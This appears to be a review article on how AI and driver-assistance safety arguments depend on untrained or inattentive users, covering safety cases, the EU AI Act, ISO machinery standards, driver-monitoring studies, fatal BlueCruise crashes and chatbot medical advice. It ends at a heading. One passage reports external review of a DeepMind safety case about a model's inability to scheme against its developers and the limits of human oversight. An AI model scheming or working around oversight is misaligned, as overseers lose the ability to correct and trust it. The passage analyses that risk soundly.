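# AI safety for untrained and inattentive users

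## What safety arguments assume about the user

Many AI products depend partly on their users for safety. A car that steers itself on the motorway needs a driver who watches the road. A chatbot that answers medical questions comes with advice to see a doctor. A coding agent, a program that carries out long software tasks by itself, stops so that someone can approve its next command. In a cockpit or control room, an employer selects, trains and later retests the operator, but anyone can buy or download a consumer product. Some users are untrained: nobody has required them to learn about the system or the subject on which it gives advice. Others are inattentive: they may be very well trained but are not checking the system when it goes wrong. Researchers who study AI safety for these users ask which protections still work without a professional operator, and they draw heavily on machine safety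 and the psychology of automation.

### The safety case and its human premise

Engineers in dangerous industries set out their safety argument in a document called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describe its spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Feakins and colleagues quote a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". That environment includes the people who operate the system, so if those people change, the maker needs a new safety case.

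A safety argument consists of a claim, some evidence, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. For example, the maker of a hypothetical chatbot that answers questions about painkillers might claim that adults can ask it about doses without an unacceptable risk of overdose. As evidence, the maker has a test in which one answer in 10,000 contained a dangerous dose, and a screenshot showing that every answer ends with a line about checking the packet. The maker argues that the model is rarely wrong, and that when it is wrong, the user will compare the answer with the packet and notice.

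That last step is an operator assumption, a premise about what the user knows, notices or does. Neither piece of evidence supports it, because the test measured the model and the screenshot proves only that the line exists. Without the premise, the claim rests on the one in 10,000 figure alone, which may or may not be good enough.

Assumptions about the user are easy to miss when nobody writes the argument out. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to a claim, with no argument in between. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the document serves only to approve a decision already made. It is better to state the assumption as an explicit condition ("safe if the user checks the packet"), so that a reviewer can find out whether it is true. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a category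 for such conditional claims.

Large developers also make assumptions about the people operating their models. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that a model lacks the ability to scheme, or work secretly against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes several counter-cases that external reviewers built against it. One criticizes its "unjustified reliance on human oversight". The reviewers objected that the safety case did not adequately specify what oversight would involve in practice. They added that a model's output could exceed what people can realistically review, and that overseers are prone to alert fatigue, time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever an automated system offers. If this objection applies to a leading laboratory, it applies more strongly to the maker of a consumer product,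 who cannot choose the overseers.

The assumption that a person will check the system is also common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed systems, of which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

The strength of an assumption about the user depends on the evidence for it. The assumption that "the operator monitors the automation and takes over when it fails" is well supported for an airline pilot. The airline selected the pilot, an authority licensed them for that type of aircraft, and examiners regularly retest their reactions in a simulator. An auditor can ask for the records. The same assumption has less support in the safety case for partial driving automation, where the car steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. The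 buyer passed a driving test once, possibly decades ago and in a car with no such system. The dealership doesn't examine them, so the maker has to find out from studies of ordinary drivers whether the assumption is true. Chatbot users don't have to pass any test before using the product.

### Trained oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires something like the pilot's arrangement, but only for part of the market. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for certain listed uses (Annex III) and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products (Annex I). *Article 26* requires organisations that use such a system, called deployers, to follow its instructions and assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". *Article 14* requires the supplier to build the system so that those people can understand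 its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it.

None of these obligations applies yet. The general start date was 2 August 2026, but a week earlier the European Union brought into force an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the high-risk obligations, including Articles 14 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market on those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

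The same law softened the duty on AI literacy. Companies must take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate AI on their behalf, but not of their customers. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Consumers would be outside the trained-oversight rule even if it applied today. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* excludes anyone using AI in a "personal non-professional activity" from the definition of a deployer. A hospital with a high-risk triage system will have to assign a competent person to oversee it, but someone who types the same symptoms into a chatbot at home has no such duty, and it would be odd to give them one. Cars are also mostly outside these provisions, because they fall under separate vehicle law, in a part of Annex I to which Articles 14 and 26 do not directly apply. The Act is therefore good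 evidence that European legislators think oversight takes competence and training, but it does little to provide the public with either.

The professional half of the scheme is also open to doubt. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the requirement that providers enable awareness of automation bias, arguing that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of that bias. A person may know that people over-trust machines and still approve a machine's outputs without checking them.

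### Lack of knowledge and lack of attention

Article 14 covers two abilities. Users need knowledge to understand a system's limits and interpret its output, and attention to monitor it for anomalies when little is happening. People who write about "user error" tend to treat these as one ability, but a user can have one without the other.

| | Checking when it matters | Not checking when it matters |
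|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge | An airline captain follows the instruments all the way through an automatic landing | An experienced programmer approves an agent's hundredth command of the day without reading it |
| Lacks the knowledge | A parent reads a chatbot's advice on a child's fever twice and cannot tell that the dose is wrong | A new owner answers messages while the car steers, in the belief that it can handle roadworks |

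The programmer in the top right-hand cell is a well-documented type. In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), they found both in naive and expert users, and training alone did not prevent the resulting errors. Some were errors of omission, where a person missed a problem that the automation had failed to flag, and some were errors of commission, where a person made a mistake by following the automation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds, from the same review, that experts lost their vigilance because the automation was reliably right, and regained it when its reliability varied. Better models may therefore not solve the problem, since they give users less reason to check the output.

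The parent, by contrast, is already trying as hard as anyone could, so a reminder to be careful would not help. They lack a fact they need, such as the maximum dose for the child's weight. More explanation from the system may not provide it either. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

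Real users don't always fit into a single category. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects, meaning errors that produce no visible failure, because they ran generic checks and did not look for evidence that would have exposed the particular fault. They were checking the agent's work, but they didn't know which check would find the defect. An operator's assumption that "the user reviews the output" would have been true of them, but it would have been no assurance that they would catch these defects.

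Lack of training and inattention need different remedies. A camera that detects a driver looking away can restore attention, but it cannot teach the driver what the car is unable to detect. A tutorial can teach that, but it won't keep the driver watching the road six months later. A maker needs to know which problem its users have before choosing a remedy, and for a mass-market product it is prudent to assume they have both.

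### Design first, instructions last

Machine builders met this problem long before anyone worried about chatbots. Their basic reference is ISO 12100, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which sets out an order in which designers should reduce a risk. Definitions of the steps appear in the draft of a new edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025):

1. Inherently safe design removes the hazard, or reduces the risk, by changing the machine itself.
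2. Safeguarding uses guards and protective devices against hazards that the designer cannot reasonably eliminate.
3. Information for use consists of signals, labels, warnings and the handbook.

The designer of a paper-cutting machine might first make the opening too narrow for a finger. If the job needs a wider opening, the designer can add a guard that stops the blade when the guard is lifted, or a control that works only with both hands on the buttons. ISO points out that a two-hand control protects only the person pressing it, so a colleague's fingers are still at risk. A warning label comes last and covers any remaining risk.

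An older edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003), explains the order. Measures built into the machine are likely to stay effective, whereas experience has shown that even well-designed safeguards "may fail or be violated" and information for use "may not be followed". A narrow opening requires nothing of the user. A guard works only if people don't tie it back with string, and a label works only if somebody reads it, understands it, remembers it and acts on it every time.

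OSHwiki, the encyclopedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, adds the measures that the machine's user takes, which in a factory means the employer. Factories have supervisors and training days, but by OSHwiki's figures, around 300 people still died at work in 2021 in accidents related to machinery and equipment. A household has nobody to take the measures an employer would.

The AI Act adopts nearly the same sequence for high-risk systems. In the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, suppliers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add mitigation and control measures for the risks they cannot eliminate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. They must also consider what knowledge, experience and training they can expect the deployer to have. For a consumer chatbot, the supplier can expect none of these.

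The analogy with machinery is imperfect because a narrow opening keeps fingers out every time, whereas training a language model to avoid dangerous answers only makes such answers rarer. Much of what AI developers call safe design is therefore closer to a machine guard, which usually works but which a determined or unlucky user can get past. The closest equivalent to a narrow opening is to leave out an ability altogether, since an assistant with no access to a bank account cannot empty it, whatever anyone types.

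ISO 12100 also accounts for people who don't follow instructions, through the concept of foreseeable misuse. The standard defines intended use as use in accordance with the information for use, and on that definition alone, designers could ignore a person who never opened the handbook. It defines foreseeable misuse as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Designers must include such misuse when they set the limits of the machine, before they start listing hazards. A note in the 2024 draft excluded misuse that is illegal or not readily predictable. Reaching into a jammed machine to save time is foreseeable misuse, and by the same reasoning, so is believing an AI's fluent answer without looking anything up.

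The AI Act's definition is almost the same but adds foreseeable interaction with other systems. Under the Act, a product's intended purpose also depends partly on its promotional and sales material, so a company cannot advertise a medical companion and then treat medical questions as misuse.

One rule built on this concept has applied since 2 December 2026. The amended Act bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not intended for that purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the supplier lacks reasonable safeguards that account for foreseeable misuse. The recitals' examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, output filters and abuse detection, none of which requires the user to read anything.

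### Counting the harms that get through

A simple formula shows how much weight an operator assumption carries:

$$\text{expected harms} = \text{uses} \times \text{hazard rate} \times (1 - \text{catch rate})$$

The hazard rate is the share of uses in which the system produces something dangerous. The catch rate is the share of those dangerous outputs or actions that a person or an automated check stops. For simplicity, each uncaught hazard counts as one harm, and all harms are weighted equally.

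Suppose people use a product a billion times and one use in 10,000 produces a hazard, for a total of 100,000 hazards. (These numbers are invented.) If users catch 90% of the hazards, 10,000 harms remain, but if they catch only 14%, 86,000 remain. The model is the same in both cases and would get the same score on any test that leaves people out. To get back to 10,000 harms at the lower catch rate, the maker would have to cut the hazard rate to one in 86,000 uses.

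An average catch rate can also hide large differences between users. If a tenth of the hazards reach people who catch 95% of them, and the rest reach people who catch 5%, the overall rate is 14%. A company that tested the product only on people like the first group, such as its own engineers, would report 95%, which is accurate only for that group.

A maker also cannot work out the catch rate from people's general competence. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for judging safety by the chance that human and AI fail together. In its example, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right 60% of the time. They fail jointly in 8% of cases (0.2 × 0.4), while the person alone would fail in 20%. This multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently. If the AI is also wrong in every case the person gets wrong, the joint failure rate is 20%,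 the same as for the person alone. Some overlap is likely when people see the AI's answer before forming their own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes programmers who adopted an assistant's assumptions after reading its output, and concludes that people become less independent of a machine with exposure to it. The formula should therefore use the catch rate for the hazards this system actually produces, among people who have already seen its answer.

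Lowering the hazard rate can also lower the share of hazards that users catch. Parasuraman and Manzey's experts relaxed because the automation was so often right. If a developer halves the hazard rate from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, but users who used to catch half of the hazards come to trust the product and stop checking, 50,000 harms still get through in a billion uses, the same number as before. How much real users would relax has to be measured, but a safety case that combines this year's hazard rate with last year's catch rate assumes that they won't relax at all.

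A safety property holds for untrained and inattentive users if the claim stays true when the formula uses the catch rate observed among those users instead of the one the maker assumed. Who should pay for the remaining harms is a separate question, and courts give warnings some weight in deciding it.

Suppose the maker in the example claims at most 20,000 harms in a billion uses. With 100,000 hazards, the claim is true only if users catch at least 80% of them. It is true at the assumed catch rate of 90% and false at the observed 14%. The maker could make the claim true by cutting the hazard rate to one in 43,000 uses, if users still caught 14% of hazards. Cutting the rate to one in 50,000 would leave only 20,000 hazards, so the claim would be true even if users caught none.

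## Ordinary drivers supervising automated cars

Partial driving automation has produced the fullest public record of what happens when a safety argument depends on an ordinary person's attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, reports that more than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered such a system (IIHS, 2024). Researchers have filmed drivers using these systems for weeks at a time, and federal investigators have reconstructed fatal crashes from the cars' data. This evidence shows in detail how the operator assumption fails, though it doesn't provide a single catch rate to put into the formula.

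### How driver monitoring works

Carmakers know that drivers' attention wanders, so most of these cars check for it. The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E is a well-documented example, because two of them were in fatal crashes that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how Ford's system, BlueCruise, supervises the driver. With a last step that some other makers add, the loop runs like this:

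1. A sensor estimates whether the driver is paying attention. Some cars measure torque, the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. In hands-free mode the Ford relies on a camera that faces the driver and estimates the direction of gaze. Only the windshield counts as the right place to look.
2. A timer runs while the driver looks elsewhere. Ford's allows five seconds.
3. Alerts escalate from a dashboard message and a chime to a continuous sound and a signal the driver can feel.
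4. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car slows. The Ford brakes to about 6 mph, or to a stop if it cannot detect the lane lines.
5. In some cars the feature then locks, and the driver cannot switch it on again for the rest of the trip.

Any sign of attention sends the loop back to the start. A driver can keep it there indefinitely by applying force to the wheel or looking in the right direction, depending on what the sensor measures, but a driver who does either may still not have noticed a stopped car.

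The quality of these loops varies a lot. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports tests of 14 systems. To meet the requirements, a system had to give two kinds of alert at once within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging, and add a third kind or start slowing the car before 20 seconds. By 35 seconds it had to be slowing the car, and it also had to call for help and lock the driver out of the system for the rest of the drive. One system was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Seven gave no double alert in the first 15 seconds, and three took no emergency action if the driver ignored every warning. But at least one system did well in each test category, so the IIHS concluded that the fixes already existed and that some needed only a software update.

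### Why watching a reliable system is hard

A driver who steers has to look at the road to stay on it. Once the car steers itself, looking away usually does no harm, and the driver's remaining job is to wait for a rare event.

People are bad at spotting rare events, even while they are looking. The NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which people briefly viewed road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. In an earlier experiment, half of the scenes contained hazards, and people reached 80% accuracy from clips lasting less than half a second. These were laboratory tasks from two separate studies, so the exact figures won't carry over to a motorway. The pattern is still a problem for carmakers, because better automation makes hazards rarer.

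Looking back at the road doesn't restore attention at once. The NTSB describes a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds from collision, just after the driver looked up from a display inside the car. Drivers who had looked down for less than 1.1 seconds reacted in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. Those who had looked down for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and crashed more often. These drivers were steering for themselves, and a driver whose car has been steering for the last twenty minutes could well be slower.

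### What drivers learned in a month

Laboratory studies can show that monitoring is hard for people who try, but not how much effort drivers make in everyday driving. To study that, the IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent volunteers cars fitted with recording equipment for about a month.

The first of these studies covered ten drivers of a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which requires hands on the wheel. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020).

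IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) summarises two larger analyses that followed. In one, 29 volunteers each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups: those who drove before either update, those who drove after an update to lane centering, and those who drove after a further update to the attention reminders. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than without it. The first two groups did so more in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group's rate stayed steady, but its drivers were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system.

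The study can't establish that the new reminders stopped the upward drift in the third group, because the researchers had also changed their recruitment after the second group and enrolled only people who drove a lot on highways. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said that the team could not attribute the differences to the software.

The other study examined how drivers respond to the warnings. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Tesla's Autopilot then measured attention only by torque on the steering wheel. If it detected no hands for a short while, it showed an icon, a flashing blue light and a written instruction to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did nothing, louder and more urgent alarms followed, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and locked the feature for the rest of the trip.

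The volunteers drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or roughly one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

| Tesla study, first week to fourth week | Change |
|---|---|
| Initial reminders per 1,000 miles | up 26% |
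| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | down 64% |
| Looking away, hands off the wheel and other activities around the alerts | up |

Together, the first two rows show that a reminder in week four was about 70% less likely to escalate than one in week one. In a sense the drivers had become much more responsive, because they had learned how long the timer ran and what reset it. An engineer who saw only the escalations would not know that the drivers also looked away more, did other things more and held the wheel less than they had at first, both during the alerts and in the ten seconds before and after them. The longer they used the system, the sooner they let go of the wheel again once an alert had stopped.

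These drivers responded faster than before, whereas in habituation people stop responding to a signal that keeps repeating without consequence. But their response no longer had much to do with the road. They may have learned this from the sensor. About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough to register, so a driver who was already holding the wheel still had to nudge it to silence the alert.

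The Tesla study had a small sample of fourteen people in one model of car, and Tesla has since added camera monitoring. The effect of the warnings on crashes is also uncertain. Long lapses of attention are more dangerous than short ones, so warnings that shorten lapses may help. But the IIHS points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, took it as evidence that escalating reminders are very good at changing what drivers do, though the reminders have to target the right behavior.

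### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, and the Ford's driver had a clear view for about 12 seconds. The driver of a car farther ahead had seen the Honda and changed lanes.

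The Ford's driver had been following directions to a charging station on the centre screen. The monitoring system recorded where he looked in the last five seconds, in this order:

| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

He got no alert in those five seconds. Ford's timer reset whenever the camera detected a forward look of at least 0.2 seconds, so each glance at the road gave him another five seconds before an alert. The system classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the screen was also shorter than the two-second maximum that the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), recommends for in-car displays. The problem was the total time he spent looking away, which the NTSB estimated at 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds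 before the crash. He had received two earlier alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after at least five seconds of looking away.

The driver was hardly an untrained user. He had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience with the car and intoxication as factors. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may have believed this, since the car had carried on as normal after two alerts. More instruction would probably not have saved anyone here, but a timer that added up glances away from the road might have. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, already requires such a timer for its top ratings.

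Nine days after the second crash, the IIHS published its safeguard ratings. The Mach-E rated poor overall, but Ford's systems met every requirement for attention reminders and came very close to meeting those for driver monitoring. In that test, the driver deliberately looks away and keeps looking away. Ford's monitoring and reminders handled this well, but they failed with a driver who kept looking up, as people do when they believe they are supervising the car.

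The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024. Another Mach-E in hands-free mode, travelling at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit, hit two stationary cars and killed both of their drivers. The monitoring system recorded, with high confidence, that the Mach-E driver's eyes were on the windshield throughout the last five seconds. A still image from the same camera showed her holding an object that looked like a phone. When investigators recreated her position in a similar car, the system consistently classified looking at a phone in the driver's forward line of sight as looking at the road. The NTSB could not examine her phone and called its use likely but not certain.

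### Speed, braking and alcohol

Neither car braked. Both had automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent, and neither driver had turned it off. In San Antonio the system never detected a hazard. In Philadelphia the car detected the stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with too little confidence to act on it.

Ford told investigators that it had designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph, because radar can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and a car that brakes hard for nothing on a motorway endangers the traffic behind it. Ford considered its handling of false detections consistent with the rest of the industry. It also said that current emergency braking was unlikely to react to a stationary car at night and at motorway speed. These engineering trade-offs are real, but Ford let drivers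 use hands-free mode at up to 80 mph. At night, between 65 and 80 mph, the driver was almost the only protection against hitting a stopped car, and the owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

The hazard extends beyond Ford. In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

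Speed made the Philadelphia crash worse. At 45 mph, the driver would have had a clear view for nearly eight seconds instead of about five, and the NTSB found that the collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to help. Ford had a feature that could follow the posted limit, but BlueCruise worked without it, and even with it on, drivers could set a speed 20 mph over the limit. Drivers could also turn off emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise.

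A new federal standard should eventually make safety depend less on the driver. From September 2029, most new cars sold in the United States must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and must at least begin to brake at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB estimated how such braking might have changed the San Antonio crash. If the car had begun braking from 74 mph at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph. The risk of a serious or fatal injury in such a collision is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

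Alcohol played a part in the Philadelphia crash and possibly in the San Antonio one. The NTSB estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal standard of 0.08, and thought that cannabis might have added to her impairment. In San Antonio, the driver of the stationary Honda had been drinking, which may be why he had stopped there. Drunk driving is a highly foreseeable form of misuse, since around 30% of American road deaths from 2020 to 2023 occurred in crashes that involved it. Yet Ford's camera monitored drivers only for distraction. A separate Ford feature detects drowsiness from irregular steering, so it doesn't work when BlueCruise is steering. Congress had ordered NHTSA to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring technology against impaired driving in all new cars, but NHTSA missed the deadline.

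In April 2026 the NTSB wrote to Ford's chief executive, asking the company to improve its driver monitoring (NTSB, 2026). The system should warn drivers when short distractions add up, and distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object between the driver and the road. The NTSB also asked Ford to require emergency braking to be active whenever BlueCruise is on and to set tighter limits on speeding. It requested a reply within 90 days. The recommendations cover new vehicles, and the NTSB has no power to enforce them.

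Ford's difficulty in learning about the crashes matters as much for a safety case as the faults themselves. Ford heard about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. Its data programmes did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off. A maker without this data can't know how often its drivers fail to catch a hazard, so it can't update its assumption that they will catch it. The NTSB, which had been asking for better data since 2017, asked NHTSA to require automatic crash notification and better data recording in all cars with partial automation.

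### Tesla's sleeping drivers

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane. Its Full Self-Driving system also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes, but despite the name it is partial automation, and the driver has to supervise it. Tesla says both require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. In 2023 the company recalled about 2 million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on American roads, to improve how Autopilot checks that drivers are paying attention.

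Reports of people sleeping at the wheel of moving Teslas continued after the recall. In September 2026 NBC News identified 43 videos that appeared to show this, 17 of them from that year. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois then wrote to the transportation secretary, asking whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when something blocks the cabin camera or interferes with detection. He also asked for protection against "foreseeable misuse", a concept that machine designers use too. Tesla had no immediate comment. Fadilpasic's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (2026) says that by late November the reports covered dozens of dangerous instances in the United States and Canada.

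Forty-three videos are weak evidence of how common sleeping at the wheel is among millions of cars, since people post what is unusual and some may have been acting. The videos do suggest that the monitoring can miss even a sleeping driver. Some owners also defeat it on purpose. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) quotes an explanation from one owner who sleeps at the wheel: "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." That is one man's account, but it matches what Parasuraman and Manzey found in experts whose automation was reliably right. It also suggests that these drivers don't lack information. The Dutch regulator makes drivers pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch on Full Self-Driving, but a man who already knows that sleeping is forbidden would presumably pass.

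Krishnamoorthi's letter also objected to a prompt that may encourage drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects that they are drowsy. He said this raised "a fundamentally different safety question". Tesla's own conditions require a fully attentive supervisor, yet the prompt encourages drivers to take on that role when the car has just detected that they are unfit for it. Automation could keep a drowsy driver from drifting off the road, but this justifies the prompt only if the system is safe with an inattentive driver, which Tesla does not claim.

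NHTSA has two larger investigations open. One, which it escalated in March 2026, covers 3.2 million Teslas and concerns whether Full Self-Driving fails to detect poor visibility or to warn the driver about it. The other covers 2.9 million vehicles and began in October 2025, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In both, the automation may be partly at fault, but the consequences depend on whether the driver is watching.

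Drivers can also cause crashes while the feature is switched on. In Texas, a Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports the NTSB's finding that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the automation. NHTSA is also investigating, according to Campbell (2026) in *NTSB Investigators Confirm Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving System In Fatal Crash*. An override is meant to let a person correct the machine, but it also allows the person's own mistakes to take effect.

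### Crash benefits and shared steering

So far, there is little evidence that partial automation prevents more crashes than inattention causes. The IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared Nissan and BMW vehicles with different combinations of features. In the insurance data, Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding partial automation brought no further reduction. The BMW claims data also showed no statistically significant extra benefit from partial automation.

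In police crash records, Rogues with partial automation had the lowest front-to-rear crash rates, but Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS concluded that something else about the cars or their drivers explained the gap. Compared with Rogues that had no crash avoidance features, rates were 49% lower with warning and emergency braking, 54% lower with adaptive cruise control as well, and 62% lower with the partial automation package. Cicchino found the same apparent benefit on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to switch the system on. The differences were also greatest in the dark, and the cars with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights.

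The cars in these studies dated from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better. Neither data set recorded whether the automation was on at the time of a crash. The studies don't show that partial automation makes crashes more common, either, but they do show how easily a raw comparison can mislead. The same caution applies to any carmaker's figures for crashes per mile with its system switched on, including Tesla's. If those miles come from newer cars or easier roads, the figures overstate the benefit of the automation.

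Emergency braking has a better record than partial automation and requires nothing of the driver until the last moment. For drivers who still want partial automation, one promising change is to give them something to do. Some systems, including those from General Motors and Tesla, switch off lane centering as soon as the driver steers. Others, including those from Ford and Nissan, allow shared steering, in which the driver can move the car within its lane while the system stays on. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 regular users of both kinds of system.

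The respondents watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. When their car was about to pass a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, owners with shared steering were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely when the pickup was weaving. Most owners believed their car shared the steering whether or not it did, so the difference probably didn't come from reading about the feature. Mueller suggested that people whose system cuts out every time they steer grow reluctant to touch the wheel, because switching it back on is a nuisance.

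A survey records intentions, and people who buy Fords may differ from people who buy Teslas. Each group did include one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so the comparison is at least balanced in that respect. BlueCruise shares the steering, yet it was on in both of the crashes that the NTSB investigated. Shared steering may make drivers readier to act once they have noticed a hazard, but the drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia never noticed the hazard.

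## What is lost between a chatbot and a lay user

Someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden pain may be paying very close attention, but they often don't know which facts matter or how to judge the reply. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

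In a medical conversation, the user affects the hazard rate in the formula for expected harms as well as the catch rate. The model has only the user's description to go on, so a poor description can lead it to give a dangerous answer even if it would have handled a doctor's description correctly. The same user then has to notice that the answer is dangerous.

### One headache, two descriptions

In a trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), two volunteers described the same condition to OpenAI's GPT-4o in slightly different words and received very different advice. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, both were acting out a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke in which blood floods the space around the brain. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to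 light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to seek immediate medical attention. The other called it a "terrible headache". GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room, which could kill a person with this kind of bleed.

A doctor would ask how fast the headache came on, because a severe headache that starts suddenly is a classic warning sign of bleeding. A patient has no particular reason to mention it. The exchange can fail at any of five stages:

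1. The user decides what to mention, and may leave out the sudden onset because nobody has told them it matters.
2. The model infers what could be wrong. Without the onset, it may settle on migraine, a much more common cause, when it should ask.
3. The model answers. It may give the wrong advice, or put the right advice ("go to hospital if this came on suddenly") after four paragraphs on water and painkillers.
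4. The user interprets the answer, and may remember only the most reassuring possibility.
5. The user acts, or understands perfectly well that they should go to hospital and decides to wait until morning.

The result can be bad even if no single stage is. If each of the five stages worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole exchange would work 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Perfecting one stage would raise that only to 66%. Real stages aren't independent, which helps designers, because a good question from the model at the second stage can make up for an omission at the first.

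### The trial with 1,298 people

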